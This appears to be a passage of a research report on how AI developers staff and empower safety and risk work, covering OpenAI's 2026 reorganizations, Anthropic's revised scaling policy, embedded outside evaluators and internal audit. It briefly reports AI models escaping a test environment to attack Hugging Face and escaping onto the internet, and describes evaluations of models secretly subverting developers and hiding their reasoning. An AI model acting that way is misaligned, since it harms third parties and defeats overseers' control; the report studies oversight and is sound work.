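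The people with authority over products were often unsure what their companies wanted. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports on interviews and a survey of product managers about generative AI. In the survey, 39 percent cited a lack of training as a barrier to using it responsibly, and 17 percent cited unclear expectations or uncertainty about whether the issue was relevant to their role. Without clear guidance from their organizations, individuals took on the risk themselves. Ethics staff in the earlier studies had similar complaints. This suggests that moving ethics staff into product management would not be enough if the company left its expectations vague.

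Deng and colleagues' review is the broadest summary available, but it has the same limits as the studies it covers. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. About 130 included participants from the United States, and nine included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, which gave them expertise but also some stake in the field's progress. The studies can show that the work is now more routine, but not how many products are different because of it.

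The reviewers recommend that regulators aim for substantive accountability rather than compliance with procedures. They also suggest that regulation can influence companies before it takes effect, because a company that expects a law has a reason to hire staff in advance. If so, a company that stopped expecting the law could cut the same staff without breaking any rule.

### The daily work of a specialist

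Whether newcomers keep their convictions may depend partly on their daily work. Running the formula every year kept the agency's economists practiced in the method they believed in, and their standing as experts depended on it. Ethics staff at technology companies spent much of their time building relationships with product teams and describing their concerns in terms of product quality, and their standing depended on being agreeable to people who wanted something else.

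This comparison supports only a conjecture, because the cases differ in many other ways, including country, period and job security. It suggests that specialists who are judged by other specialists, and who spend most of the week on specialist work, have less reason to adopt the product team's view than those whose performance reviews depend on that team's goodwill. An employer could arrange both conditions fairly cheaply. The drawback is that specialists who talk only to each other may keep their standards but have no influence on the rest of the organization.

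### How many posts newcomers end up holding

A calculation with invented rates can illustrate how much selective exit and socialization matter. None of the studies contains this calculation.

Suppose an agency like the one Tilcsik studied has seven decision posts, all held by incumbents at first, and newcomers fill every vacancy. If newcomers hold five of the posts ten years later, two incumbents are left. About 12 percent of the remaining incumbents therefore left each year, since 7 × 0.88¹⁰ is roughly 2.

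Newcomers rarely fill every vacancy, and they also leave. So let incumbents leave at a rate *e* each year and newcomers at a rate *q*, and let newcomers fill a share *s* of all vacancies. Call the share of posts that newcomers hold *n*. Newcomers gain a post when an incumbent leaves and a newcomer takes over, which each year happens in *es*(1 − *n*) of the posts. They lose a post when a newcomer leaves and someone with the incumbents' outlook takes over, which happens in *q*(1 − *s*)*n* of them. The share stops changing when the gains equal the losses:

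*n* = *es* / (*es* + *q*(1 − *s*))

If incumbents leave at 12 percent a year and newcomers fill half the vacancies, the newcomers' eventual share of posts depends heavily on how long they stay. If they also leave at 12 percent, they end up with 50 percent of the posts. If they leave at 36 percent, they end up with 25 percent. To reach 50 percent at that rate, they would have to fill three quarters of the vacancies.

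The formula so far assumes that nobody changes their mind. If socialization leads a fraction *c* of the newcomers in decision posts to adopt the incumbents' outlook each year, *c* is added to the denominator. The table shows several combinations, all with incumbents leaving at 12 percent a year.

| Newcomers who leave each year | Vacancies that newcomers fill | Newcomers who adopt the old outlook each year | Posts newcomers hold in the long run |
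|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Half | None | 50% |
| 36% | Half | None | 25% |
| 36% | Three quarters | None | 50% |
| 12% | Half | 12% | 25% |
| 36% | All | None | 100% |
| 12% | All | 12% | 50% |

In this model, a newcomer who adopts the old outlook does more damage than one who resigns, because a resignation opens a post that another newcomer may fill. When newcomers fill half the vacancies, an extra 12 percent a year adopting the old outlook does as much harm as an extra 24 percent leaving. If newcomers fill all the vacancies, resignations don't reduce their share, but socialization into the old outlook still cuts it to half.

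An organization that worries only about turnover among its specialists could therefore miss the larger problem. Resignations are easy to count, and people who leave sometimes explain why, but a specialist who has quietly stopped objecting still counts as a success in the staff figures.

The model assumes a fixed number of posts, but growth creates posts without anyone having to leave. If the number of posts grows at a rate *g* each year and newcomers fill the same share of the new ones, *g* is added to both *e* and *q* in the original formula. If 36 percent of newcomers leave each year, half of all openings go to them and the number of posts grows by 50 percent a year, they would end up with about 42 percent of the posts, compared with 25 percent without growth. Fast growth makes current hiring policy matter more relative to the past, so it can raise or lower newcomers' share, depending on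 whom the organization is hiring.

The model also assumes constant rates, but they probably change. Once newcomers hold several senior posts, they may choose more people like themselves, and junior specialists may see a reason to stay. The process would then speed up after a slow start, and a group that failed to reach that point might shrink for the same reasons. The model gives all posts equal weight, although a chief executive can overrule the rest. With only seven posts, chance also matters a great deal, since a single resignation can move the newcomers' share by 14 percentage points.

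## Whom do AI developers hire for safety and risk work, and what can those people decide?

Frontier AI developers employ researchers who study how models could go wrong, managers who run the tests in a frontier safety policy, and a few people who sign off on releases. Most of these *safety hires* can only advise. Chief executives, one or two senior officers and board committees have the power to approve or block a model. Most public information about 2026 concerns OpenAI, because it kept reorganizing its safety staff and journalists followed each change. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the best public evidence is still mostly their written policies.

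### What the companies put in writing

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as it stood in 2025, staff reported test results to a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders, which recommended what to do. The chief executive, or someone they chose, then made the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and the board could reverse it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave more power to one person, the responsible scaling officer, who had to approve decisions about training and releasing models along with the chief executive. Google DeepMind relied on councils of senior staff, which reviewed the company's plans when a model came close to a threshold.

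Of these, the Anthropic officer most clearly had the power to make decisions. In 2025 that officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, so he helped build the models whose release he approved. OpenAI's advisers could object to a launch but couldn't stop one, and the company's leadership appointed them.

Posts like Kaplan's are rare. When Stelling and colleagues ranked twelve companies' policies, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) scored 25 percent each for mentioning a similar role without describing it. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. The governance criteria covered decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. For each of the 780 scores behind the ranking, Stelling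 and colleagues published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

The scores show whether a document contains a commitment, not how good that commitment is, and they miss any post the document leaves out. OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness in the month the study came out and still scored zero for a risk officer. This limitation matters most for risk culture, because only staff know whether they can raise concerns as freely as a policy promises.

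The gap between the typical policy and the best practice at any company was also widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while analyzing AI risks may need methods still in development. If so, most developers could fix much of their governance without new research, for example by naming an officer and specifying what that officer can refuse.

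### Safety and research under one executive

In July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head in 2024, when his predecessor left to co-found another AI company. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Wired, reports that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models do what their developers intend), became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under her.

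Chen's reasons were that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate, and that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Some evidence supports the second reason, since ethics staff at technology companies achieved more when product teams consulted them early.

Evidence from banks suggests a reason to worry when one person heads both safety and research. In Aebi and colleagues' small sample, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than those whose officer reported to the board. A shared head of safety and research can settle a disagreement between the two herself, and nobody above her may learn of it, whereas a disagreement between separate heads goes up to somebody who hears both.

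But Glaese came from alignment, and the reorganization put her in charge of research as well. Tilcsik's economists changed their agency after they got the Old Guard's jobs, and a safety specialist with authority over research is closer to that position than one who writes memos to researchers. Whether she uses that authority as they did probably depends on what OpenAI rewards her for. A vice president whose bonus and reputation depend on shipping models will feel the same pressure as the product managers in the ethics studies, whatever she believed when she took the job.

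### The head of preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design safeguards. The team therefore did much of the work that the company's frontier safety policy depends on. Its leadership changed often.

The first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had directed a center on making machine learning safe to deploy. In mid-2024, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Other researchers in the team left soon afterwards, according to Mint's *Things to move fast* (2026). In December 2025, the company advertised the post with base pay of up to $555,000, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). The listed duties included making sure that OpenAI developed and deployed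 its systems safely. In February 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

Ellul and Yerramilli treated a risk officer's pay as a sign of power within a bank, and by that measure the advertised job looked important. Altman also said that he and Scandinaro would work closely on changes "across our entire company". But the duties and salary in the listing don't show that the person hired could refuse a launch.

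The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team less than six months after Scandinaro arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that this came weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then "our head of safety". Scandinaro stayed at the company, and *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Adnkronos article relaying the Financial Times, reports that he moved to work on the risks of AI systems that can improve themselves.

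In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now handle separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. Constantin's article argued that no single team did, while OpenAI answered that Jain did.

Spreading the work across teams could help, because a cybersecurity team that has to assess its own subject can't leave the checking to a central office, the way trading desks may have left it to chief risk officers. But some judgments require looking at all the risks together, such as whether several moderate ones add up to a reason for delay, and a head of safety with many other duties may have little time for those.

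Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy, and announced his return in October. In his post, reproduced in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he wrote that "we've since entered a different regime of AI progress". The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to return to work on how fast AI should advance and what this meant for the company's strategy. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), neither man mentioned a formal title.

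A respected adviser who works next to the chief scientist may well have more influence than a head of preparedness whom nobody consults. But that influence lasts only as long as the chief scientist wants the advice, and a reorganization could end it, as happened to some ethics staff.

### Where they learned the job

Scandinaro was on the technical staff at Anthropic for less than a year. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind for nearly three years, working on synthetic data for the Gemini models. He had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots. Madry is an academic computer scientist. Heidecke had spent five years at OpenAI. As far as press reports show, none of the three came from auditing or from safety work in an older industry such as aviation.

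OpenAI's recruits mostly know the same methods as the people they are there to check, unlike the recruits at Tilcsik's agency, who brought a method that the Old Guard had never learned. Shared methods help, since somebody who has never trained a model will struggle to tell whether a test for dangerous abilities was any good. They also affect what recruits think of as normal, because a safety manager who has worked only at AI developers has learned how much risk AI developers accept, much as bank directors from the finance industry had presumably learned what banks accept.

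Hiring from a rival can still bring in different standards, if the rival has them. Anthropic had a reputation for being more careful than its competitors, and some people there belong to a wider community of safety researchers whose respect they value. When Scandinaro joined OpenAI, he wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", so he apparently arrived with strong views. But his nine months at Anthropic followed a much longer period in product work, and his job history can't show which shaped him more.

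Developers can also move existing staff into safety and risk work. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Security includes the protection against theft that frontier safety policies call for. Engineers who built a product know its weak points, so they could probably start faster than outsiders.

Reassignment tests a different idea from the one in Tilcsik's study, however, because the move didn't change the engineers' professional background, and they had already learned how Anthropic works. If the company wanted more security work and lacked people to do it, moving 150 engineers solves the problem. If product teams were resisting security rules, newcomers' convictions would matter, and these engineers aren't newcomers. It is also easier to move engineers back to a product than to dismiss a group of specialists. Reassigned engineers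 may see security as one more task, as college facilities staff tended to see recycling, although those who work on it full time may come to take more pride in it.

### Who left in 2026

| Person | Work | When they left |
|---|---|---|
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | July |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, OpenAI | By mid-August |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics, OpenAI | By mid-August |
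| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | September |
| David Robinson | Led the writing of safety reports, OpenAI | Early October |

Bakalar left OpenAI after less than a year as head of ethics, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). By Adnkronos's count, the company had already dissolved three teams that worked on long-term risks or on its mission: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and, early in 2026, Mission Alignment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, treats Heidecke's exit as part of the same long series of departures.

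ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists senior commercial people who left OpenAI around the same time as the safety staff, including a chief revenue officer who had also served less than a year and a former chief operating officer. The safety departures alone therefore don't establish that OpenAI was driving out safety staff in particular. Testing that would require comparing how fast safety staff and other staff of the same rank left, and no such figures are public. The departures do show that the company's safety leadership was unstable in a year when OpenAI said its models were becoming more dangerous.

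Robinson's departure is the most relevant to how newcomers change an organization because he led the writing of the safety reports that came out with each major OpenAI launch. Tilcsik's economists also began by preparing documents for outsiders, but they stayed until they could make the decisions. Robinson resigned and, according to Infobae, wrote an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI companies, including OpenAI, weren't being careful enough and that OpenAI's culture was broken. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

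Robinson may have been sensible to leave. Unlike the economists, he had no mandatory retirements to wait for, and someone who thinks the danger is close has less reason to be patient. A public essay may also put more pressure on the company than another internal memo. But the company will now either leave his job empty or fill it with someone who knows why he left.

When Coxon resigned, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and that "neither company is acting responsibly." He wasn't a safety hire, so his exit takes nobody away from the safety teams, but it removes a worried person from the work that makes models more capable, where an objection might have had more effect. Schneider's theory predicts that the people who remain in such work will worry less on average.

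Worry doesn't always make people leave, though. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was still at Anthropic when La Nación reported this in October. People with the same fears can reasonably disagree about whether they will do more good inside an AI company.

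### A critic on OpenAI's board

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's commercial arm. He had worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and was a technology adviser to the US government. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano will sit on the Safety and Security Committee and attend the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

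The committee has a stronger claim to blocking power than any other part of OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. A seat there therefore comes closer to a decision-making role than most safety jobs do, although Christiano is one of several members and has no vote on the company's commercial decisions.

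Evidence from banks gives some reason to think such an appointment could help, because Ellul and Yerramilli linked lower losses mainly to good oversight by the board. Christiano knows the subject better than almost any director could, and his four years on the staff should help him ask the right questions. Those years also mean he isn't a complete outsider, although he returned after five years away. How often the committee meets, and whether it sees test results before the company sets a launch date, will matter at least as much as who sits on it.

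The day after he joined, Christiano wrote that rapid progress could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He had joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that his appointment was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that the rest of the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

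Christiano seems to have seen the danger of becoming a ceremonial hire, like Meyer and Rowan's Nobel Prize winner, and refused in advance to let his reputation serve as proof that OpenAI was safe. OpenAI still benefits from his presence, since appointing a public critic makes a company look more trustworthy. But it has also given him access to its safety decisions, and people would notice if he resigned in protest. The threat of resignation may give him more influence than his vote does, though he can resign only once.

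### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some of the newest people working inside these companies are employed by other organizations. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that assess AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

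The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms and approves of all four choices. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions (which Apollo calls subversion) and whether OpenAI would notice. The assessment covers four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
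2. Models don't attempt it even in demanding tests that try to provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. If a model planned to do it, the reasoning behind the plan would be detectable.

Each claim backs up the others. For instance, a model that hides its intentions could pass the tests in the second claim, but the training data in the first and the records of real use in the third give two more chances to catch it. If the fourth claim were false, clean results on the other three would mean less. A developer's routine tests could easily miss hidden intentions, so it is valuable to have specialists look for them from inside.

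Goodfire will have interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its first round of assessments focuses on models during training and internal use, where its own safety staff have also been working.

The evaluators have no say over whether a model is trained or released. Their influence comes from what they can publish, which the terms limit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

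That last rule would seriously hinder anyone trying to find out whether a policy is ceremonial. Under Apollo's terms, Tilcsik would have needed the agency to confirm what its officials told him, or documents to prove it. The rule is less of a problem for technical questions about models, because Apollo can test the models directly.

Thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives assessors access according to what each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can notice problems nobody had thought to evaluate. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies made with President Trump in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Thezvi hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access and gives OpenAI some credit for agreeing to it voluntarily. Both points seem right. Six people for four months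 is a small team by these companies' standards, but more than outsiders have usually had.

Unlike safety hires, the evaluators don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, and they do specialist work alongside colleagues who share their standards. They should therefore be less likely to adopt the company's outlook. But their employers may want another contract from OpenAI, a problem auditors in other industries also face.

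### The missing internal auditor

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that developers add what corporate governance calls internal audit, a permanent team that evaluates whether the company's risk management works, stays independent of senior management and reports to the board.

He places it in the *Three Lines Model*, a common way of dividing up risk work:

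- The first line builds and sells the product and is ultimately responsible for its risks.
- The second line gives the first line expert help, monitors it and challenges it.
- The third line, internal audit, takes no part in the core work and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

In the three lines of defense model, the teams that train models at an AI developer are the first line, and most safety hires belong to the second. OpenAI's July reorganization put both lines under one vice president. Outside evaluators belong to none of the three lines, and Christiano sits on the board that a third line, internal audit, would report to.

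Suppose a policy requires a developer to test, before every release, whether the model gives help with biological weapons. The second line runs the test or advises on it. An internal auditor would check whether the test happened before the launch decision, whether anybody changed the passing score afterwards, and whether the person who approved the release saw the result. The auditor would then report to the board without first clearing the findings with the executive who wanted a quick release.

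Schuett thinks internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Such a contact might have helped Dave, the ethics worker who left his company for lack of whistleblower protection. Schuett cites studies in other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though companies with good controls may also be more likely to invest in auditors.

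He acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize a practice that doesn't work. Critics have also attacked the Three Lines Model itself. It is especially popular in finance, where the experience of risk officers showed that a sound structure guarantees little.

Developers don't appear to have widely adopted Schuett's proposal for internal audit. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on it, and the changes at OpenAI that attracted attention in 2026 concerned outside assessors and a new director. These changes overlap with Schuett's proposal but don't replace it, because Apollo's team will leave after four months and a director sees what the company prepares for the board. An internal auditor would still be there for the next model and could look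 at files that nobody had prepared for review.

A developer that did create the post would probably need a team with both certified auditors and safety researchers. Few certified auditors could tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities measures anything useful. Safety researchers could, but they may have trained with the people whose work they would be auditing and may hope to work with them again.

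## Have safety hires made AI developers' policies bind?

Most safety hires at AI developers can only advise, so the best evidence of their influence is what their companies do when caution means delay or lost money. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly made several such decisions since 2023. In some of them, a written policy clearly delayed the company or cost it money. It is harder to show that safety hires were the reason.

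### The computing power OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years and said it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing power to the work, according to Shapira's opinion piece from that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

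This commitment was more serious than a statement of values, because AI researchers can do little without computing power and every team wants more of it. Yet less than a year later the team no longer existed. Half a dozen people familiar with it told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20 percent and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

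daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That figure is second-hand and Fortune's sources are anonymous, but the accounts agree that the team got far less than OpenAI had announced.

The promise was also vague. According to one person cited by Quartz, OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year for four years. Fortune describes it as a share of the computing power available in 2023, which would be much less than the same share of later capacity because OpenAI keeps buying chips. As an invented example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its capacity doubled every year, a fifth of each year's capacity would total 300 units over four years. A fifth of the original 100 would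 total 80 units if provided every year and 20 if spread over all four years. Even the smallest version comes to 5 percent of the first year's capacity each year, so a share of 1 to 2 percent would probably have broken the promise on any reading. But unlike Tilcsik's economists, researchers asking for chips had no agreed figure to cite.

Unlike most ethics staff at technology companies, the Superalignment team had one of the company's most senior people, Sutskever, among its leaders. That didn't help, because other people allocated the chips. But the team may also have lost his protection early. Goldman notes that he seemed to disappear from view after Sam Altman, briefly dismissed in late 2023, returned as chief executive. The outcome could therefore reflect a lost power struggle as much as a weak promise.

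### How Anthropic's policy got filters built

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, although it had no proof that a model had become dangerous.

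The most detailed account of what followed is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky writes that he helped the evaluation organization METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one, and joined full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, reporting to the responsible scaling officer. He was therefore a safety hire who already believed in the kind of policy he was hired to work on, much as Tilcsik's recruits believed in formulas.

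Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their restrictions) on the weapons topics that Level 3 covered. Researchers prioritized filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure partners selling Anthropic's models used the same filters.

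These people had different managers and different ideas of what was dangerous, but they all knew from the written policy what the company had publicly committed to. The responsible scaling officer met regularly with the departments involved, and Anthropic published a report explaining how it met the standard. When somebody later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

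This is good evidence that a policy affected daily decisions, and that people whose job was to apply it helped. The evidence comes from insiders, but Karnofsky credited the old policy with this success while arguing for replacing it, which makes him a little more credible. He is also unsure whether the filters were worth all the effort. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) agrees that the policy led to stronger safeguards and adds that their cost was reasonable.

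Security worked out less well. The policy's concern with theft led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, so that a thief would struggle to copy a whole model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping skilled employees who already had access to the models, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the new controls. If Karnofsky is right, a team could have worked hard to comply and still left the company less secure than it might have been, which would be a mild case of means-ends decoupling.

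### The specialist who removed the pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, which dropped the policy's strictest promise. Earlier versions had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky, a safety hire, writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy.

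One of Karnofsky's reasons is that he saw no plausible way for Anthropic to have the next set of safeguards ready without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. People at Anthropic generally understood those safeguards to require protecting models from theft by state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND judged that the highest level of security it describes is not currently possible and would probably require help from the government.

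He also thinks that pausing alone would achieve little. Some companies not far behind Anthropic would see it as an opportunity. A pause also wouldn't necessarily alarm governments, because the evidence would be too unclear to prove the model safe or to persuade anyone that it was dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced Level 3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomized trial.

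Karnofsky argues that if a company must stop work once it admits that a model has crossed a threshold, everybody who interprets the test results has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. He says he felt enormous pressure of this kind, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Research on decoupling would predict the same thing. Tilcsik's Old Guard followed the formula for part of the money and kept the rest outside it. Similarly, a developer could leave its thresholds unchanged and keep finding that no model has reached them.

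Finally, Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given burden on the business. He fears that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work in general. The banks' chief risk officers reasoned similarly when they compared each risk with the profit it brought, though they aimed to raise returns and he aims to reduce risk. Even so, someone who always asks how much a safeguard burdens the business will find it hard to defend a wide margin of safety whose benefit nobody can measure.

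### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 divides the old policy into things Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and things it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the Level 3 safeguards but now only recommends protection against theft by states. The company will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mainly because everybody knew a goal was public and had the leadership's support. On that view, the prospect of embarrassment, an annoyed leadership and a poor performance review will still motivate people without the threat of a pause, though he admits this is an open question.

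Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, are more worried. They think that dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway will not cause the alarm that a pause would. Anthropic also still largely judges its own progress, since outside reviewers have to examine the Risk Reports only under narrow conditions. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have made the Roadmap more like a budget. (The Superalignment team's experience suggests that such a promise would need precise terms.)

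They also point out a smaller change that has attracted less attention. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for AI research, and Anthropic no longer commits to providing that explanation.

On balance, Williams and Freund prefer the new version, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. The old pledge also had an escape clause, which in 2023 applied only to an extreme emergency. Later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still believed the pledge was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that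 impression.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and correctly notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He had, however, helped develop the idea behind them. Newcomers can more easily put a neglected policy into practice because they have no habit of ignoring it. Being new may also make it easier to drop a promise that somebody else made.

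Karnofsky may simply have come to see things the way his employer did. His case is unusual because he had put his views in writing before he joined. The 2023 METR post that he quotes already said that a careful developer might carry on if others were racing ahead, so he did not join Anthropic believing that one developer should pause alone. But the post also said that such a developer should tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe, and Karnofsky now says he would tone that language down. He attributes the change to what he learned about how ambiguous the tests are, and Anthropic's experience supports him. A year among colleagues who wanted to keep building could have had the same effect, though, and anyone with a financial stake in a developer has a reason to prefer a policy that can't stop it.

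Karnofsky acted differently from Tilcsik's economists partly because the rules differed. The agency's officials could have applied its whole formula in any year they chose. Karnofsky was in charge of a rule that he thought his company could not follow, and he loosened it because he wanted to reduce risk. So a specialist's background may help predict their goals, but it is a poor guide to whether they will ask for stricter rules.

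### Two reasons to slow down at OpenAI

OpenAI made its largest concessions to safety in the summer and autumn of 2026, when it repeatedly stopped or delayed work on its most capable models. Some of these steps followed a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and others followed an accident.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
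| July to August | Paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | The same attack |
| August 7 | Paused work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements | A finding that Astra might be at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks |
| Until August 28 | Held back its largest planned training run | Both the attack and the finding about Astra |
| September 3 | Began releasing Astra, but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group | A confirmed Critical rating |
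| About September 20 | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model's escape onto the internet |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not link the company's first response to the Hugging Face attack to a written threshold. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, and its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. The company could therefore have followed its policy closely and still had the accident. In the same post, it said it would extend the framework to cover training as well as release.

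An outside report had warned of this gap 15 months before the attack. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, said there appeared to be no rules for how companies use their most advanced models internally. It recommended that developers extend their safety policies to internal use, test models for scheming before that use, and set up a team and a board to supervise it. OpenAI introduced something close to one of these recommendations only after the accident, when it added an alignment test for Astra that a model must pass before staff can use it. Similarly, the memos at Tilcsik's agency offered good advice for years before anybody with authority acted on it.

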